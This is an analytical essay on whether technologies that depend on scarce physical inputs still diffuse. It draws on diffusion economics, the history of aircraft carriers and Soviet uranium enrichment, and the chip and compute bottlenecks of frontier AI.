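# Does Technology Still Spread When It Depends on Scarce Physical Inputs? Enrichment, Aerospace, Lithography and Frontier AI

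## What does it mean to say that knowledge always spreads?

Technology diffusion is the spread of a technology from the people who first have it to others. Economists study it because catching up tends to be cheaper than inventing. In *Compound Rates of Growth*, an Econlib encyclopedia entry, the economist Paul Romer traces part of China's fast growth after 1975 to firms that brought in ideas already in use elsewhere. Security scholars study diffusion because weapons spread too. Governments and companies often try to slow diffusion with patents, secrecy and export controls. Critics often reply that this is futile because knowledge always spreads.

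The reply fits software well. A program can be copied at almost no cost and runs on machines that most of its users already own. Other technologies also need a scarce physical input, meaning a material, machine, plant or service that few can make or buy. Enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the fissile isotope uranium-235, takes large specialised plants. Very few firms can build the parts inside a modern jet engine or the machines for lithography, the printing of circuit patterns on silicon with light. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given date, has methods and trained models that can be copied like software, but it also depends on chips, factories, electricity and capital, which cannot.

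People who say that knowledge always spreads can mean the strong claim that every technology soon reaches everyone who wants it, or the weak claim that secrets eventually leak.

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Michael Bhaskar come close to the strong form of the claim in *The Coming Wave*, which Porchlight Books excerpted in 2024. Almost every foundational technology, they write, obeys a "seemingly immutable law": its price falls, people need less skill to use it, and "ultimately it proliferates, far and wide." "Almost" leaves room for exceptions and "ultimately" sets no date, and both matter to a government deciding whether to guard something for the next ten years. Their examples, which run from pickaxes and pottery to phones and planes, are all technologies that did spread, so we can't tell from them how many did not. Even among these examples, planes are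 used all over the world, but only a few countries can build the engines.

The weak form is close to a truism. Anyone can discover facts about nature, so a secret can spread without being stolen. The Livermore Radiation Laboratory in California tested this in the 1960s with its Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*. The laboratory chose three young physicists because they lacked knowledge of nuclear weapons, gave them access only to unclassified material, and asked them for a credible bomb design. They produced one on paper, but a small country that repeated their work would still have lacked the plutonium or enriched uranium to build the bomb.

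### Knowledge, production and use

Knowledge of how a thing works can spread without the ability to make it, and the ability to use it can spread without either. Suppose a famous bakery prints its bread recipe in the newspaper, but the bread needs a special oven, and the only firm that builds the oven refuses to sell one to a baker across town. She now knows the recipe but still can't make the bread. Her neighbours, who never read the recipe, can eat the bread as long as the famous bakery sells it to them. Romer uses cooking as a metaphor for the whole economy in his Econlib entry, where he notes that the supply of ingredients limits how much cooking anyone can do.

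Alexander Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, divides the process more finely for nuclear technology. In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, he writes that new users first gain access to a technology (the only stage he calls "diffusion"), then put it into production or widespread use, and then rebuild their existing systems around it. Meanwhile, other states try to contain or reverse what has happened. The obstacles differ by stage. Export controls, monitoring and sabotage can block access. A country that gets past them may lack the skills or industrial base to produce anything, and one that can produce may be too badly governed to rebuild its systems around the technology.

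Some countries also lose interest. Japan, Sweden and Switzerland all explored nuclear weapons, and Montgomery thinks the lack of a clear motive did much to keep them from going further. The strong claim concerns everyone who wants a technology, so a country that could have built a bomb but chose not to doesn't count against it, and doesn't show that controls worked.

### Why a public idea can leave the capability private

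Paul Romer's *Endogenous Technological Change* (1990) distinguishes rival goods from non-rival ones, a standard way in economics to separate a product from the knowledge of how to make it. Only one person at a time can use a rival good, such as an oven or a chip. A non-rival good, such as a formula or a design, can be used by any number of people without leaving less for others. Romer acknowledges that a design has to be stored on paper or a disk, but copying it costs very little compared with creating it.

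Economists call a good excludable if its owner can keep other people from using it, which is separate from whether the good is rival. Excludability depends on law and technology as well as on the good itself. Encryption can make a program excludable although the program is non-rival. A space in a shopping-centre car park is rival, but Romer points out that guarding it would cost more than it is worth.

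He writes output as F(A, X), where A stands for the non-rival inputs and X for the rival ones. To scale up production, a firm needs to copy only the rival inputs:

F(A, λX) = λF(A, X)

His example is a computer disk drive. A firm spends 10,000 hours of engineering time on the design, builds a $10 million factory, hires 100 workers and makes 100,000 drives a year. To double its output, it needs a second factory and another 100 workers, but not a second design. This reuse makes ideas so valuable for growth, and it is also why people expect them to spread. But a follower who has only the design produces nothing, because when λ is zero in the equation, output is zero however good A is.

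In practice, followers often have money, labour and most of the equipment but lack one item in X. Their output then depends on how well the other inputs can replace it. If extra labour and electricity can do a missing machine's job badly, the follower produces less or produces at higher cost. If nothing can do the job, the follower produces nothing. A public idea therefore becomes a public capability only if the rival inputs are available too. This condition is easy to overlook because most software meets it, since the main rival input is an ordinary computer.

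With nuclear weapons, it is much harder to forget that written information is not enough to build a technology. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article for the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Dennis gives what he calls an incomplete list of what a country needs to build the bomb. It includes enriched uranium or plutonium, processing plants, physicists, chemists, specialists in materials and electronics, computational power, money, a place to test, and institutions able to run a very large construction project.

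Several of the items are people, who carry knowledge that, unlike a design, cannot be fully written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi (1962), in *Tacit Knowing*, began with the remark that "there are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist can stay upright without being able to explain how, and may even have the wrong explanation. In Polanyi's view, reading the symptoms of every disease in a textbook is useless to medical students until they learn to apply what they read at the bedside. A teacher can help, but the pupil still has to discover something the teacher could not put into words.

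*Learning to build the bomb*, in Physics Today, attributes the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge to Graham Spinardi and Donald MacKenzie, two scholars of weapons technology. Explicit knowledge can be put into words or symbols, so a document or computer file can carry it. Tacit knowledge has never been put into words, and perhaps cannot be, so it moves mostly from person to person. Romer points out that a design costs next to nothing to copy, whereas teaching a second person to add costs as much as teaching the first. Skill is therefore rival, and an engineer with a feel for centrifuges can't be in two plants at once. A craft that nobody practises for a generation can also disappear, which is about the only real exception to the weak claim.

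The Pakistani metallurgist A.Q. Khan stole centrifuge plans from Urenco, a European enrichment consortium, and his supply network later passed them to Iran and Libya. According to Montgomery, the plans were incomplete and inaccurate. They also lacked the designers' reasons for choosing particular materials and tolerances. Khan later said that the Iranians and Libyans "didn't have the required infrastructure, the trained manpower or technical know-how." North Korea, another of his customers, picked a better design and was probably making the parts domestically by 2009. Missing know-how can apparently delay one country for years and stop another altogether, even when their plans come from the same source.

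### Lag, exclusion and four questions

A lag is the time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching the same one. Exclusion means that the follower never gets there. The weak claim is compatible with a lag of any length, and even with exclusion from production, since a secret can leak to people who can't act on it. The strong claim rules out both exclusion and long lags. In practice, exclusion and long lags are hard to tell apart, because a long lag that hasn't ended looks just like exclusion. Even from the historical cases, we can conclude only that a follower has not caught up *yet*, and give some reasons to expect that it will or won't.

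A delay in a technology's spread can be useful even if it is certain to end. The AI policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", in which society can prepare its defences. The buffer's value depends on its length, which has varied widely among past technologies, and on whether anyone uses it.

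She also distinguishes two targets that are easy to confuse, the moving frontier and a fixed level of capability, such as being able to help a novice attack a power grid. In AI, the cost of training the best model keeps rising while the cost of repeating a given result falls steeply. A follower can therefore reach the leader's old level every couple of years without ever catching up. A quoted lag is ambiguous unless it is clear which target is meant and whether the lag is in knowledge, production or use.

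How long a scarce physical input can hold followers back depends mostly on whether those who control the input can withhold it, whether a better method can replace it, whether its cost falls, and whether the finished product can be copied freely.

The same questions apply to the baker across town. If ten firms sold the oven, or if used ones turned up at auctions, one firm's refusal to sell would matter little. Withholding works best when there are few suppliers and shipments are hard to hide. If she couldn't get the oven, she might find that a covered iron pot in an ordinary oven gives nearly the same crust. This is substitution, which means reaching the same result by a method that needs less of the scarce input. Toner uses a thought experiment to show what substitution can do to a control regime. Suppose advances in bomb design kept reducing how much uranium a weapon needs and how enriched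 it must be. At first inspectors would only have to watch large stocks and advanced plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Toner notes that AI has developed this way, though nuclear technology has not.

Or the oven might get cheaper until the baker, or someone willing to lend her one, can afford it. Unlike with substitution, the follower still needs the same input, but can now afford more of it. Falling cost also helps the leader, who can buy more ovens with the same money.

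Scarce inputs do much less to limit the spread of a technology if the finished product can be copied freely, because one leak, or one producer willing to give it away, can supply the world. A jet engine can't be copied this way. Someone who has one engine can take it apart and learn the shape of its parts, but not how to cast them.

### What an AI system consists of

AI needs the fourth question more than the other technologies do, and the reason lies in how developers make it.

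An AI *model* is a computer program that has learned patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most current models are neural networks, layers of simple connected units that turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer.

*Training* is the process that builds the model. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, and when the model makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the connections between its units. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the first stage alone takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

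A model's *weights* are the numbers, learned in training, that set the strength of each connection. Anyone with the file of weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training. Some developers publish their weights, which makes the model "open-weight", and nobody can recall them afterwards.

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Analysts often count it in equivalents of one chip, Nvidia's H100. Training takes a great deal of compute at once. Running the finished model for users, called inference, takes some every time, and newer "reasoning" models take more because they work through long intermediate steps before answering.

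An AI company uses scarce chips, which are rival in Romer's terms, to produce model weights, which are non-rival and can be copied like a recipe. Enriched uranium, by contrast, is as rival as the centrifuges that produce it.

The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think these facts favour fast diffusion. Their Knight First Amendment Institute paper, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), argues that controls on nuclear weapons were at least somewhat enforceable because the weapons depend on enriched uranium, while AI has no equivalent physical bottleneck. It adds that AI's core techniques are well known and that rival states can match the frontier "within months." The free copying of weights is strong evidence that dangerous capabilities are hard to keep out of general circulation, which is their concern, but weaker evidence about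 who can train the next frontier model. Toner, who shares most of their scepticism, thinks export controls on chips are useless against somebody with eight processors in a basement, but much more realistic as a way to limit how many players can build the clusters that frontier training needs, which may hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Even with a free copy of the weights, a country that wants to serve millions of users needs far more chips than a hobbyist does.

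## How long did past technologies take to spread, and what slowed them?

Economists have timed the spread of many ordinary industrial products and found that knowledge of new products spreads much faster than their production or use. In 1985 Edwin Mansfield, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, published a survey of 100 American firms. He found that rivals generally knew of a firm's decision to develop something new within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year. If a firm takes three years to bring a product to market, its competitors will probably learn of the project before the product goes on sale.

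Firms take longer to build on what a rival knows. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to trace ideas through the American economy, and estimates that the most common delay between firms is 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

Copying the product also costs money. In 1981, Mansfield, Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner studied 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms. Competitors had already imitated 34 of them, and for the other 14 the innovating firm estimated how much imitation would cost and how long it would take. Mansfield reports in *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* that imitators spent on average about 65 percent as much as the innovator and took about 70 percent as long. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40 percent or more than 90 percent as much as innovation, and for one in seven it cost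 at least as much. In many of those cases, the innovator had know-how from long experience that no patent disclosed.

Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, traces much of the variation in imitation cost to the share of the innovator's spending that went to research. His definition of imitation cost includes the imitator's plant and equipment as well as its research. Romer's distinction between rival and non-rival inputs suggests why this share would matter. Suppose a product cost $100 million to launch, $80 million of it for research and $20 million for the factory. An imitator who learned the results of the research might need to spend little more than $20 million. If the research had cost $20 million and the factory $80 million, the imitator would still have to spend $80 million on a factory.

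Patents slowed imitation less than one might expect. Competitors copied 60 percent of the successful patented products within four years, and a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by 11 percent (about 30 percent for drugs). Firms relied more on keeping their production methods at home. In 1974, seven large chemical companies expected to use foreign subsidiaries to exploit 72 percent of their entirely new products abroad, but only 17 percent of their entirely new processes. They planned to use exports for the other 83 percent of processes, so foreign customers would get the goods without the method. Managers told Mansfield that it is harder to tell whether a foreign firm is illegally copying a process than a product.

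All of these imitators could hire engineers and buy machines on an open market, so the study offers little evidence about followers who can't.

### From invention to use around the world

The best-known measurements across countries come from the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn. Their 2008 paper, *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, covers 15 technologies in 166 countries between 1820 and 2003. They define the adoption lag as the time between a technology's invention and a country's adoption of it.

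For most countries there are no records of what share of firms or households had taken up a technology each year. There are records of total use, such as the number of cars on the road, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the adoption date from the shape of the growth in use:

m = β₁ + y + β₂t + β₃[(μ − 1) ln(t − T) − (1 − α)(y − l)]

Here m is the logarithm of use, t is the year, y is the logarithm of national output and y − l is the logarithm of output per head. The constants μ and α come from other evidence. The term ln(t − T) identifies T, the year in which the country adopted the technology. This term climbs steeply at first and then flattens, and its slope, 1/(t − T), is ten times as large ten years after adoption as it is a hundred years after. If use is still climbing fast in one country when it has levelled off in another with similar income growth, the first country probably adopted the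 technology later.

They fitted the equation to the United States first, because they trusted its data most. For every other country they kept the American values of β₂ and β₃ and estimated only β₁ and T. For steam and motor ships, counting from the first American steamboat patent in 1788, the method gives adoption dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria.

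The average lag was 47 years and the median was 35. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in the published version of the paper, put the average at 45. Lags differed enormously between technologies, as these nine of the fifteen show:

| Technology | Year of invention | Countries with a usable estimate | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 54 | 118 |
| Passenger railways | 1825 | 60 | 101 |
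| Electricity | 1882 | 93 | 57 |
| Cars | 1885 | 76 | 46 |
| Passenger aviation | 1903 | 50 | 34 |
| Blast oxygen steel | 1950 | 39 | 16 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 70 | 14 |
| MRI scanners | 1977 | 12 | 5 |
| Internet | 1983 | 60 | 8 |

For each decade later that a technology was invented, countries adopted it an average of 4.3 years sooner after its invention. Differences between technologies directly account for 54 percent of the variation in these lags, and differences between countries for only 18 percent. This is a reason to be wary of any general law about how fast technology spreads.

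*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a more recent working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo for the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations patent agency, extends the exercise to 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average lag of 41 years. Solar power took 56 years, electric cars 37, and fourth-generation (4G) mobile networks two. These lags depend heavily on the starting date. The paper counts solar power from 1954, when Bell Labs made a silicon cell, electric cars from a General Motors prototype in 1973, and 4G from its commercial launch in 2009. For much of solar power's 56 years, panels were too expensive for almost anybody, including rich countries.

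A technology can also arrive in a country without being widely used there. In *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito report that adoption levels vary between countries about five times as much as income per head does. Comin and Martí Mestieri studied arrival and intensity of use separately for 25 technologies in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022). According to their abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), arrival times in rich and poor countries have converged over two centuries while intensity of use has diverged. They attribute much of the growing income gap in the nineteenth century to late arrival, and the growing gap in the twentieth to less intensive use.

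Fink and colleagues put the average intensity in developing economies at 53 percent of the level in advanced ones. For 4G mobile networks the figure is 135 percent, which they take as evidence that poorer countries leapfrogged fixed lines. But they measure 4G by the number of people a network covers, which includes people who have a signal but no phone.

### What the averages leave out

These lags don't prove that technology always spreads eventually, because of how economists choose their samples. Fink and colleagues deliberately chose major technologies that are "widely adopted across both rich and poor economies." That makes sense for measuring how fast successful technologies spread, but it leaves out the failures, as Suleyman and Bhaskar's examples do. Older collections have the same problem. Stokey (2018), in *Technology Diffusion*, notes that many items in an earlier dataset on 23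 developed countries are consumer goods. The fifteen technologies in Comin and Hobijn's study are all civilian, and firms had strong reasons to sell them abroad.

The average of 47 years also leaves out countries that never adopted a technology. Fifteen technologies in 166 countries make 2,490 possible pairs, of which 1,278 had more than ten years of data. Comin and Hobijn kept 836 of those, about a third of the possible pairs. They dropped nearly a third of the 1,278 because their equation implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented. Poor records probably explain most of the gaps in the data, but a country that never used a technology could not have been included, because the calculation uses logarithms and zero has none. Comin and Hobijn acknowledge that their lags for poor countries may be too short, since data are often missing for the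 older technologies that those countries adopted slowly.

The sampling rules also shorten the measured lags of the newest technologies. The data end in 2003, and a country needed more than ten yearly observations to be included, so countries that adopted a technology much after 1993 dropped out. The study dates the internet to 1983, so its lag could hardly exceed ten years, and the longest in the sample is 11. Personal computers and mobile phones, both dated to 1973, have maximum lags of about 20 years, also roughly the limit set by the rule. The acceleration is probably still real, because the trend was almost as steep among technologies invented before 1950, for which the data could capture lags of several decades. But the eight-year figure for the internet covers only the 60 countries that adopted it early enough to be measured.

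For a study of scarce inputs, the most serious problem with the data is that they count buying a machine as adopting the technology. Comin and Hobijn measure aviation by the distance passengers fly on a country's own airlines, so a country whose airline flies second-hand Boeings counts as having adopted aviation. Importing an MRI scanner also counts as adoption. Steel and electricity are measured by output, but a country can import the furnaces and power stations that produce them. None of the fifteen measures tracks who can build the equipment. Production bottlenecks can also make buyers wait, and Mansfield mentions the Boeing 707, an early jet airliner, as a case where they slowed the spread of use.

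The record supports the narrower claim that most countries eventually get to use civilian goods that somebody is willing to sell them, and that the wait has become shorter.

### Backwardness as an advantage, and breadth of use

Some followers adopt new technologies much faster than others. An earlier paper by Comin and Hobijn found that a country's speed depended mainly on its human capital, type of government, openness to trade, and whether it had already adopted the technology's predecessors. Firms within a single rich country also differ. In American coal mining, steel, railways and brewing, it generally took more than ten years for all the major firms to adopt an important new technique. The pace depended partly on how profitable the technique was and how much investment it required.

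In his 1952 essay *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that being behind could be an advantage, because a late industrialiser can use techniques that others have already paid to develop. The further behind a country is, the more of these techniques it can adopt, so he expected its industry to grow rapidly once growth began. He also expected it to go straight to the newest and most capital-intensive methods, because disciplined factory workers are scarce in a poor agricultural country and modern machines need fewer of them. The country then has to find the capital. Britain's early factory owners had built it up gradually, while in Germany large banks supplied it and in Russia the state raised it through taxes.

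Japan took as long to adopt steam and motor ships as Latin American countries did, but it adopted technologies invented in the twentieth century about as quickly as the United States did. Similarly, Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore often had longer adoption lags than sub-Saharan Africa for technologies from before 1950, but roughly matched the rich countries for later ones. Mansfield reports that countries which start late tend to replace their old methods faster once they begin.

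But these are success stories, and backwardness alone explains little about how quickly countries adopt technology. Comin and colleagues found that countries rank in much the same order from one technology to the next, so the late adopters are mostly the same each time. Stokey reaches the opposite conclusion to Gerschenkron about machinery. Since many new technologies use more capital and less labour, she expects skilled, high-wage economies to adopt them first.

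Gerschenkron also assumes that followers can obtain the backlog. In his period they usually could. Britain restricted exports of textile machinery until 1843, but emigrating mechanics carried the designs abroad, and workshops in Belgium and New England could build the machines out of wood and iron. The restrictions covered the knowledge and the finished machines, but building the machines required no material or tool that only Britain had. Some political scientists deny that followers still have the advantage with weapons as complex as stealth aircraft.

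In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that a country's rise depends mainly on how widely its economy adopts general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which many industries can use. He thinks this matters more than dominating a few new industries and keeping the profits of being first, which is the common explanation. The benefits of general-purpose technologies take decades to arrive because firms have to redesign their work around them. Ding therefore thinks a broad supply of ordinary engineers helps a country more than a few brilliant laboratories.

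His main evidence is the period from 1870 to 1914. Germany led in chemistry and had excellent scientists. The United States had less advanced science, but it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through one industry after another and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers to use them. American productivity pulled ahead. This fits Comin and Mestieri's finding that limited use of new technologies, more than their late arrival, separated rich countries from poor ones in the twentieth century.

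Ding's argument weakens the case for guarding an invention as a route to economic power, but it is less useful for judging whether guarding an input works. Germany and the United States could both make or buy as many machine tools as they wanted, so skill and organisation limited how widely the tools spread. When a few suppliers ration the equipment, a country may have the engineers and still be unable to spread the technology widely.

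### Adoption capacity and the aircraft carrier

Weapons are a useful check on the civilian record because their makers often refuse to sell them and a few cost more than most states can pay. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, asks who adopts a major military innovation once someone has demonstrated it. His adoption-capacity theory rests on two quantities.

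Financial intensity is the money needed to adopt a technology. It is higher when each unit costs more and when there is no civilian market to share the expense. Organisational capital is a military's ability to change itself. Nobody can observe this directly, so Horowitz infers it from how much the organisation experiments, how broadly it defines its main task, and how long it has gone without a major upheaval. For example, a navy that defines its task as winning battles between battleships will resist a ship that makes battleships obsolete, but one that defines its task as controlling the sea may welcome it.

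The theory predicts how an innovation will spread from how much money and organisational change it requires. One that needs little of either spreads quickly. If it needs a lot of money but little reorganisation, the existing rich powers adopt it and the balance of power between them barely changes. If it is cheap but disruptive, newer and more flexible organisations gain, and old, wealthy ones may fall behind. An innovation that is both expensive and disruptive spreads slowly to a few adopters, and the pioneers keep their advantage for a long time. Montgomery draws on the same theory in his account of nuclear technology.

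Aircraft carriers belong in the last group. Britain completed the first one with a full flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. The Royal Navy then treated carriers mainly as support for its battleships, and for most of the next two decades the air force controlled their aircraft. The American and Japanese navies experimented more boldly with massed air attacks. Pearl Harbor in 1941 and the Battle of Midway in 1942 showed navies everywhere what carriers could do.

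Very few other navies adopted aircraft carriers. A carrier needs an air wing, escorts, supply ships, and pilots and deck crews who practise constantly. A navy that wants one at sea at all times needs about three, because the others will be in repair or training. Germany launched a carrier in 1938 and Italy began converting an ocean liner into one during the Second World War, but neither country finished its ship. After Britain retired its last large post-war carrier at the end of the 1970s, the United States was for decades the only country with a fleet of large carriers.

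Many more countries owned a carrier than could build one. Britain sold or lent surplus Second World War light carriers to Canada, Australia, the Netherlands, France, India, Argentina and Brazil. A dataset like Comin and Hobijn's would count all seven as adopters, but owning a carrier could be of little military use, as it was for Argentina in the Falklands War of 1982. Argentina prepared to attack the British fleet from its only carrier, a British-built ship bought from the Dutch, but the wind was too light for the loaded bombers to take off. After a British submarine sank the cruiser *General Belgrano*, the carrier stayed close to home for the rest of the war.

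Many governments had no use for an aircraft carrier, so we can't conclude that cost and organisation alone kept other navies from adopting them. The Soviet Union had the industry to build large carriers but for decades put its money into submarines and anti-ship missiles, which could threaten American carriers for much less. Smaller allies of the United States could rely on the American fleet. Horowitz reasonably treats such responses as alternatives to adoption, but they make it hard to tell which navies couldn't adopt carriers and which didn't want to.

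Canada, Australia and the Netherlands, all rich countries, gave up their aircraft carriers and never replaced them. India commissioned its first carrier, bought from Britain, in 1961 and its first home-built one in 2022. China bought an unfinished Soviet hull from Ukraine in 1998, completed it in 2012, and commissioned its first home-built carrier in 2019, 77 years after the Battle of Midway. China then quickly narrowed the gap with the United States. The first American carrier with electromagnetic catapults for launching aircraft entered service in 2017, and the first Chinese one in 2025.

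## Did control of uranium and enrichment plants keep the bomb from spreading?

In the autumn of 1945 only the United States had nuclear weapons, and its government had to guess how long that would last. Many physicists from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, said it could not be kept secret for long because Soviet scientists could work out the same physics. General Leslie Groves, who had run the project, agreed about the physics but thought the main obstacles were uranium ore and heavy industry, and that the Soviet Union was short of both.

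The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, compares the forecasts that Americans made of the first Soviet bomb:

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 7 to 10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952 to 1955 |
| Groves, to the House of Representatives | October 1945 | 5 to 20 years, depending on effort | 1950 to 1965 |
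| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | Perhaps 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 15 to 20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA | September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest, probably mid-1953 | 1950 to 1953 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than any of them expected. The physicists came closer than Groves, but their guesses varied. Arthur Compton, who had directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, guessed 1952 but wouldn't have been surprised if it took until 1970. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos, wrote in 1948 that the Soviets would not have a bomb for a long time, which he admitted six years later was "a bad guess."

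Groves took much of his confidence from the industrialists who had built the plants. One of them, Rafferty, told officials in 1945 that the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, used more than five million delicate barriers. According to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, he thought the Soviets would need five years to develop the barrier and at least ten to build such a plant. Groves went further in a 1948 magazine article, writing that the Soviets couldn't build a bomb in under a decade even if the United States had sent them all its blueprints on the day Japan surrendered. The drawings for Oak Ridge would have weighed more than 230 tons, according to War on the Rocks.

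### The attempt to buy up the ore

Groves also knew, unlike most of the other forecasters, that the United States and Britain had been quietly buying uranium ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo. They bought it through the Combined Development Trust, which they had set up in 1944 with Groves as chairman. According to the Nuclear Museum's *Combined Development Trust* (2014), he wanted to control the world uranium market.

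By one measure, Groves had nearly succeeded in controlling the supply of uranium. In a secret letter of December 1945, which the State Department later published as *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)* (1945), he reported that the Trust's nations controlled 97 percent of output from the countries then producing uranium. Gordin describes this as 97 percent of the world's known uranium, but the figure covers output, not deposits. Groves gave much lower figures for large low-grade deposits. Of those that miners could soon work at a profit, the British Empire held 60 percent, in South Africa, and Sweden held the rest. Looking ten years or more ahead and ignoring cost, he estimated that the Trust's nations had only 35 percent of such deposits, while Russia and Argentina had the other 65 percent.

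Groves told his superiors that complete control was impossible. He was less worried about Russian ore, which he thought the Soviets could not use "unless costs of production are completely disregarded."

Stalin did disregard them. He sent prospectors across Central Asia and took ore from mines in East Germany and Czechoslovakia. Soviet search teams had also found roughly 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany in 1945, about the amount Groves's letter treated as the smallest practicable working stock for a bomb project. In the longer run the Trust failed because it could buy only the output of existing mines, and uranium turned out to be fairly plentiful. Before the war uranium had few uses apart from making a yellow pigment, so hardly anyone had looked for it. Once governments wanted it, prospectors found new deposits.

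In Gordin's account, Groves was right about the obstacles. The shortage of uranium and the ruined state of Soviet industry slowed the Soviet project most, and the physicists had given them too little weight. Groves's mistake was to assume a normal economy, when Stalin could take labour and materials from a hungry population and strip factories from occupied countries. Stalin also had spies inside the Manhattan Project, whom Groves seems to have left out of his estimates.

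The industrialists made a different mistake. Their ten-year estimate was for a uranium enrichment plant, but a bomb can also use plutonium, which a reactor can produce from unenriched uranium. The first Soviet bomb used plutonium, so the Soviets could test it before their enrichment plant worked properly. They tested a bomb containing enriched uranium in October 1951, six years after Rafferty's estimate.

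Buying up the ore therefore probably delayed the Soviet bomb, though nobody can say by how much. It could not have kept the bomb from a government that large and ruthless. For smaller countries, ore soon stopped being scarce, and the harder problem was turning it into a bomb.

### How a small machine replaced a giant plant

Less than one percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238. FAS's *Centrifuges and Nuclear Weapon Proliferation* puts the share of uranium-235 needed at 3 to 5 percent for a typical power reactor and about 90 percent for a bomb. Because the two isotopes are almost identical chemically, a plant has to separate them by their small difference in weight. The Oak Ridge plant did this by gaseous diffusion, pumping a uranium gas through porous barriers that the lighter isotope crosses slightly more easily.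 A gas centrifuge spins the gas so that the heavier isotope drifts outwards.

R. Scott Kemp, an MIT nuclear engineer and former State Department adviser, compares the two methods to show how much easier enrichment had become. Milan (2025), *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes his comparison. At its wartime peak the Oak Ridge plant employed about 12,000 people and covered 44 acres under one roof, and by 1945 it used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. The plant would fit in a school cafeteria and could run on a single diesel generator, and in 2014 it might have cost as little as $20 million.

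The two plants did not have the same output, so part of the contrast is simply one of size. The electricity that each method needs to do the same job gives a fairer comparison. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, which count how much separating a plant has done, whatever the method. Gaseous diffusion took about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per unit, and modern commercial centrifuges take about 50. A large power reactor needs roughly 120,000 units a year for its fuel:

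Gaseous diffusion: 120,000 × 2,400 = 288 million kilowatt-hours

Centrifuges: 120,000 × 50 = 6 million kilowatt-hours

Such a reactor generates about 8 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Making its fuel by diffusion would use 3.6 percent of that, and making it with centrifuges would use less than 0.1 percent. Early, simple centrifuges were less efficient than modern ones but still used far less electricity than diffusion.

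The saving mainly lowered costs for a rich country, but it also meant a poor one didn't have to build a power station first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the wartime builders at Oak Ridge had put up what became the world's largest steam-electric plant. The Nuclear Museum's *Detroit, MI* describes the $75 million contract they gave the car maker Chrysler for the containers that held the barriers.

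Diffusion plants also had a minimum size. In *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (2008), Wood, Glaser and Kemp put the enrichment at each diffusion step at no more than 0.4 percent, compared with 20 to 50 percent for a centrifuge. Even reactor fuel therefore takes several hundred diffusion steps in a row, but only about ten centrifuge steps. A country that wanted only a little enriched uranium still had to build the full several hundred steps, whereas with centrifuges it could start small and add more.

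The centrifuge weakened control more than any leak of the old enrichment method could have, because it was a substitute that made much of the industry behind that method unnecessary. A spy who stole every drawing of the Oak Ridge plant would still have needed a manufacturer like Chrysler and a power station to build and run a copy.

The United States led in designing gas centrifuges, the better enrichment method, until the middle of the Manhattan Project, when it dropped the still-immature technology (Kemp, 2009, *Gas Centrifuge Theory and Development*). Another of Kemp's histories, recommended in *Zippe's Centrifuges* (Wellerstein, 2012), follows the centrifuge from then until it became the main proliferation worry of recent decades. The Soviet Union kept developing centrifuges with captured German and Austrian engineers and opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957. American intelligence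 watched the Soviet nuclear programme closely, but it learned of these plants only after the Soviet Union collapsed, some 34 years later.

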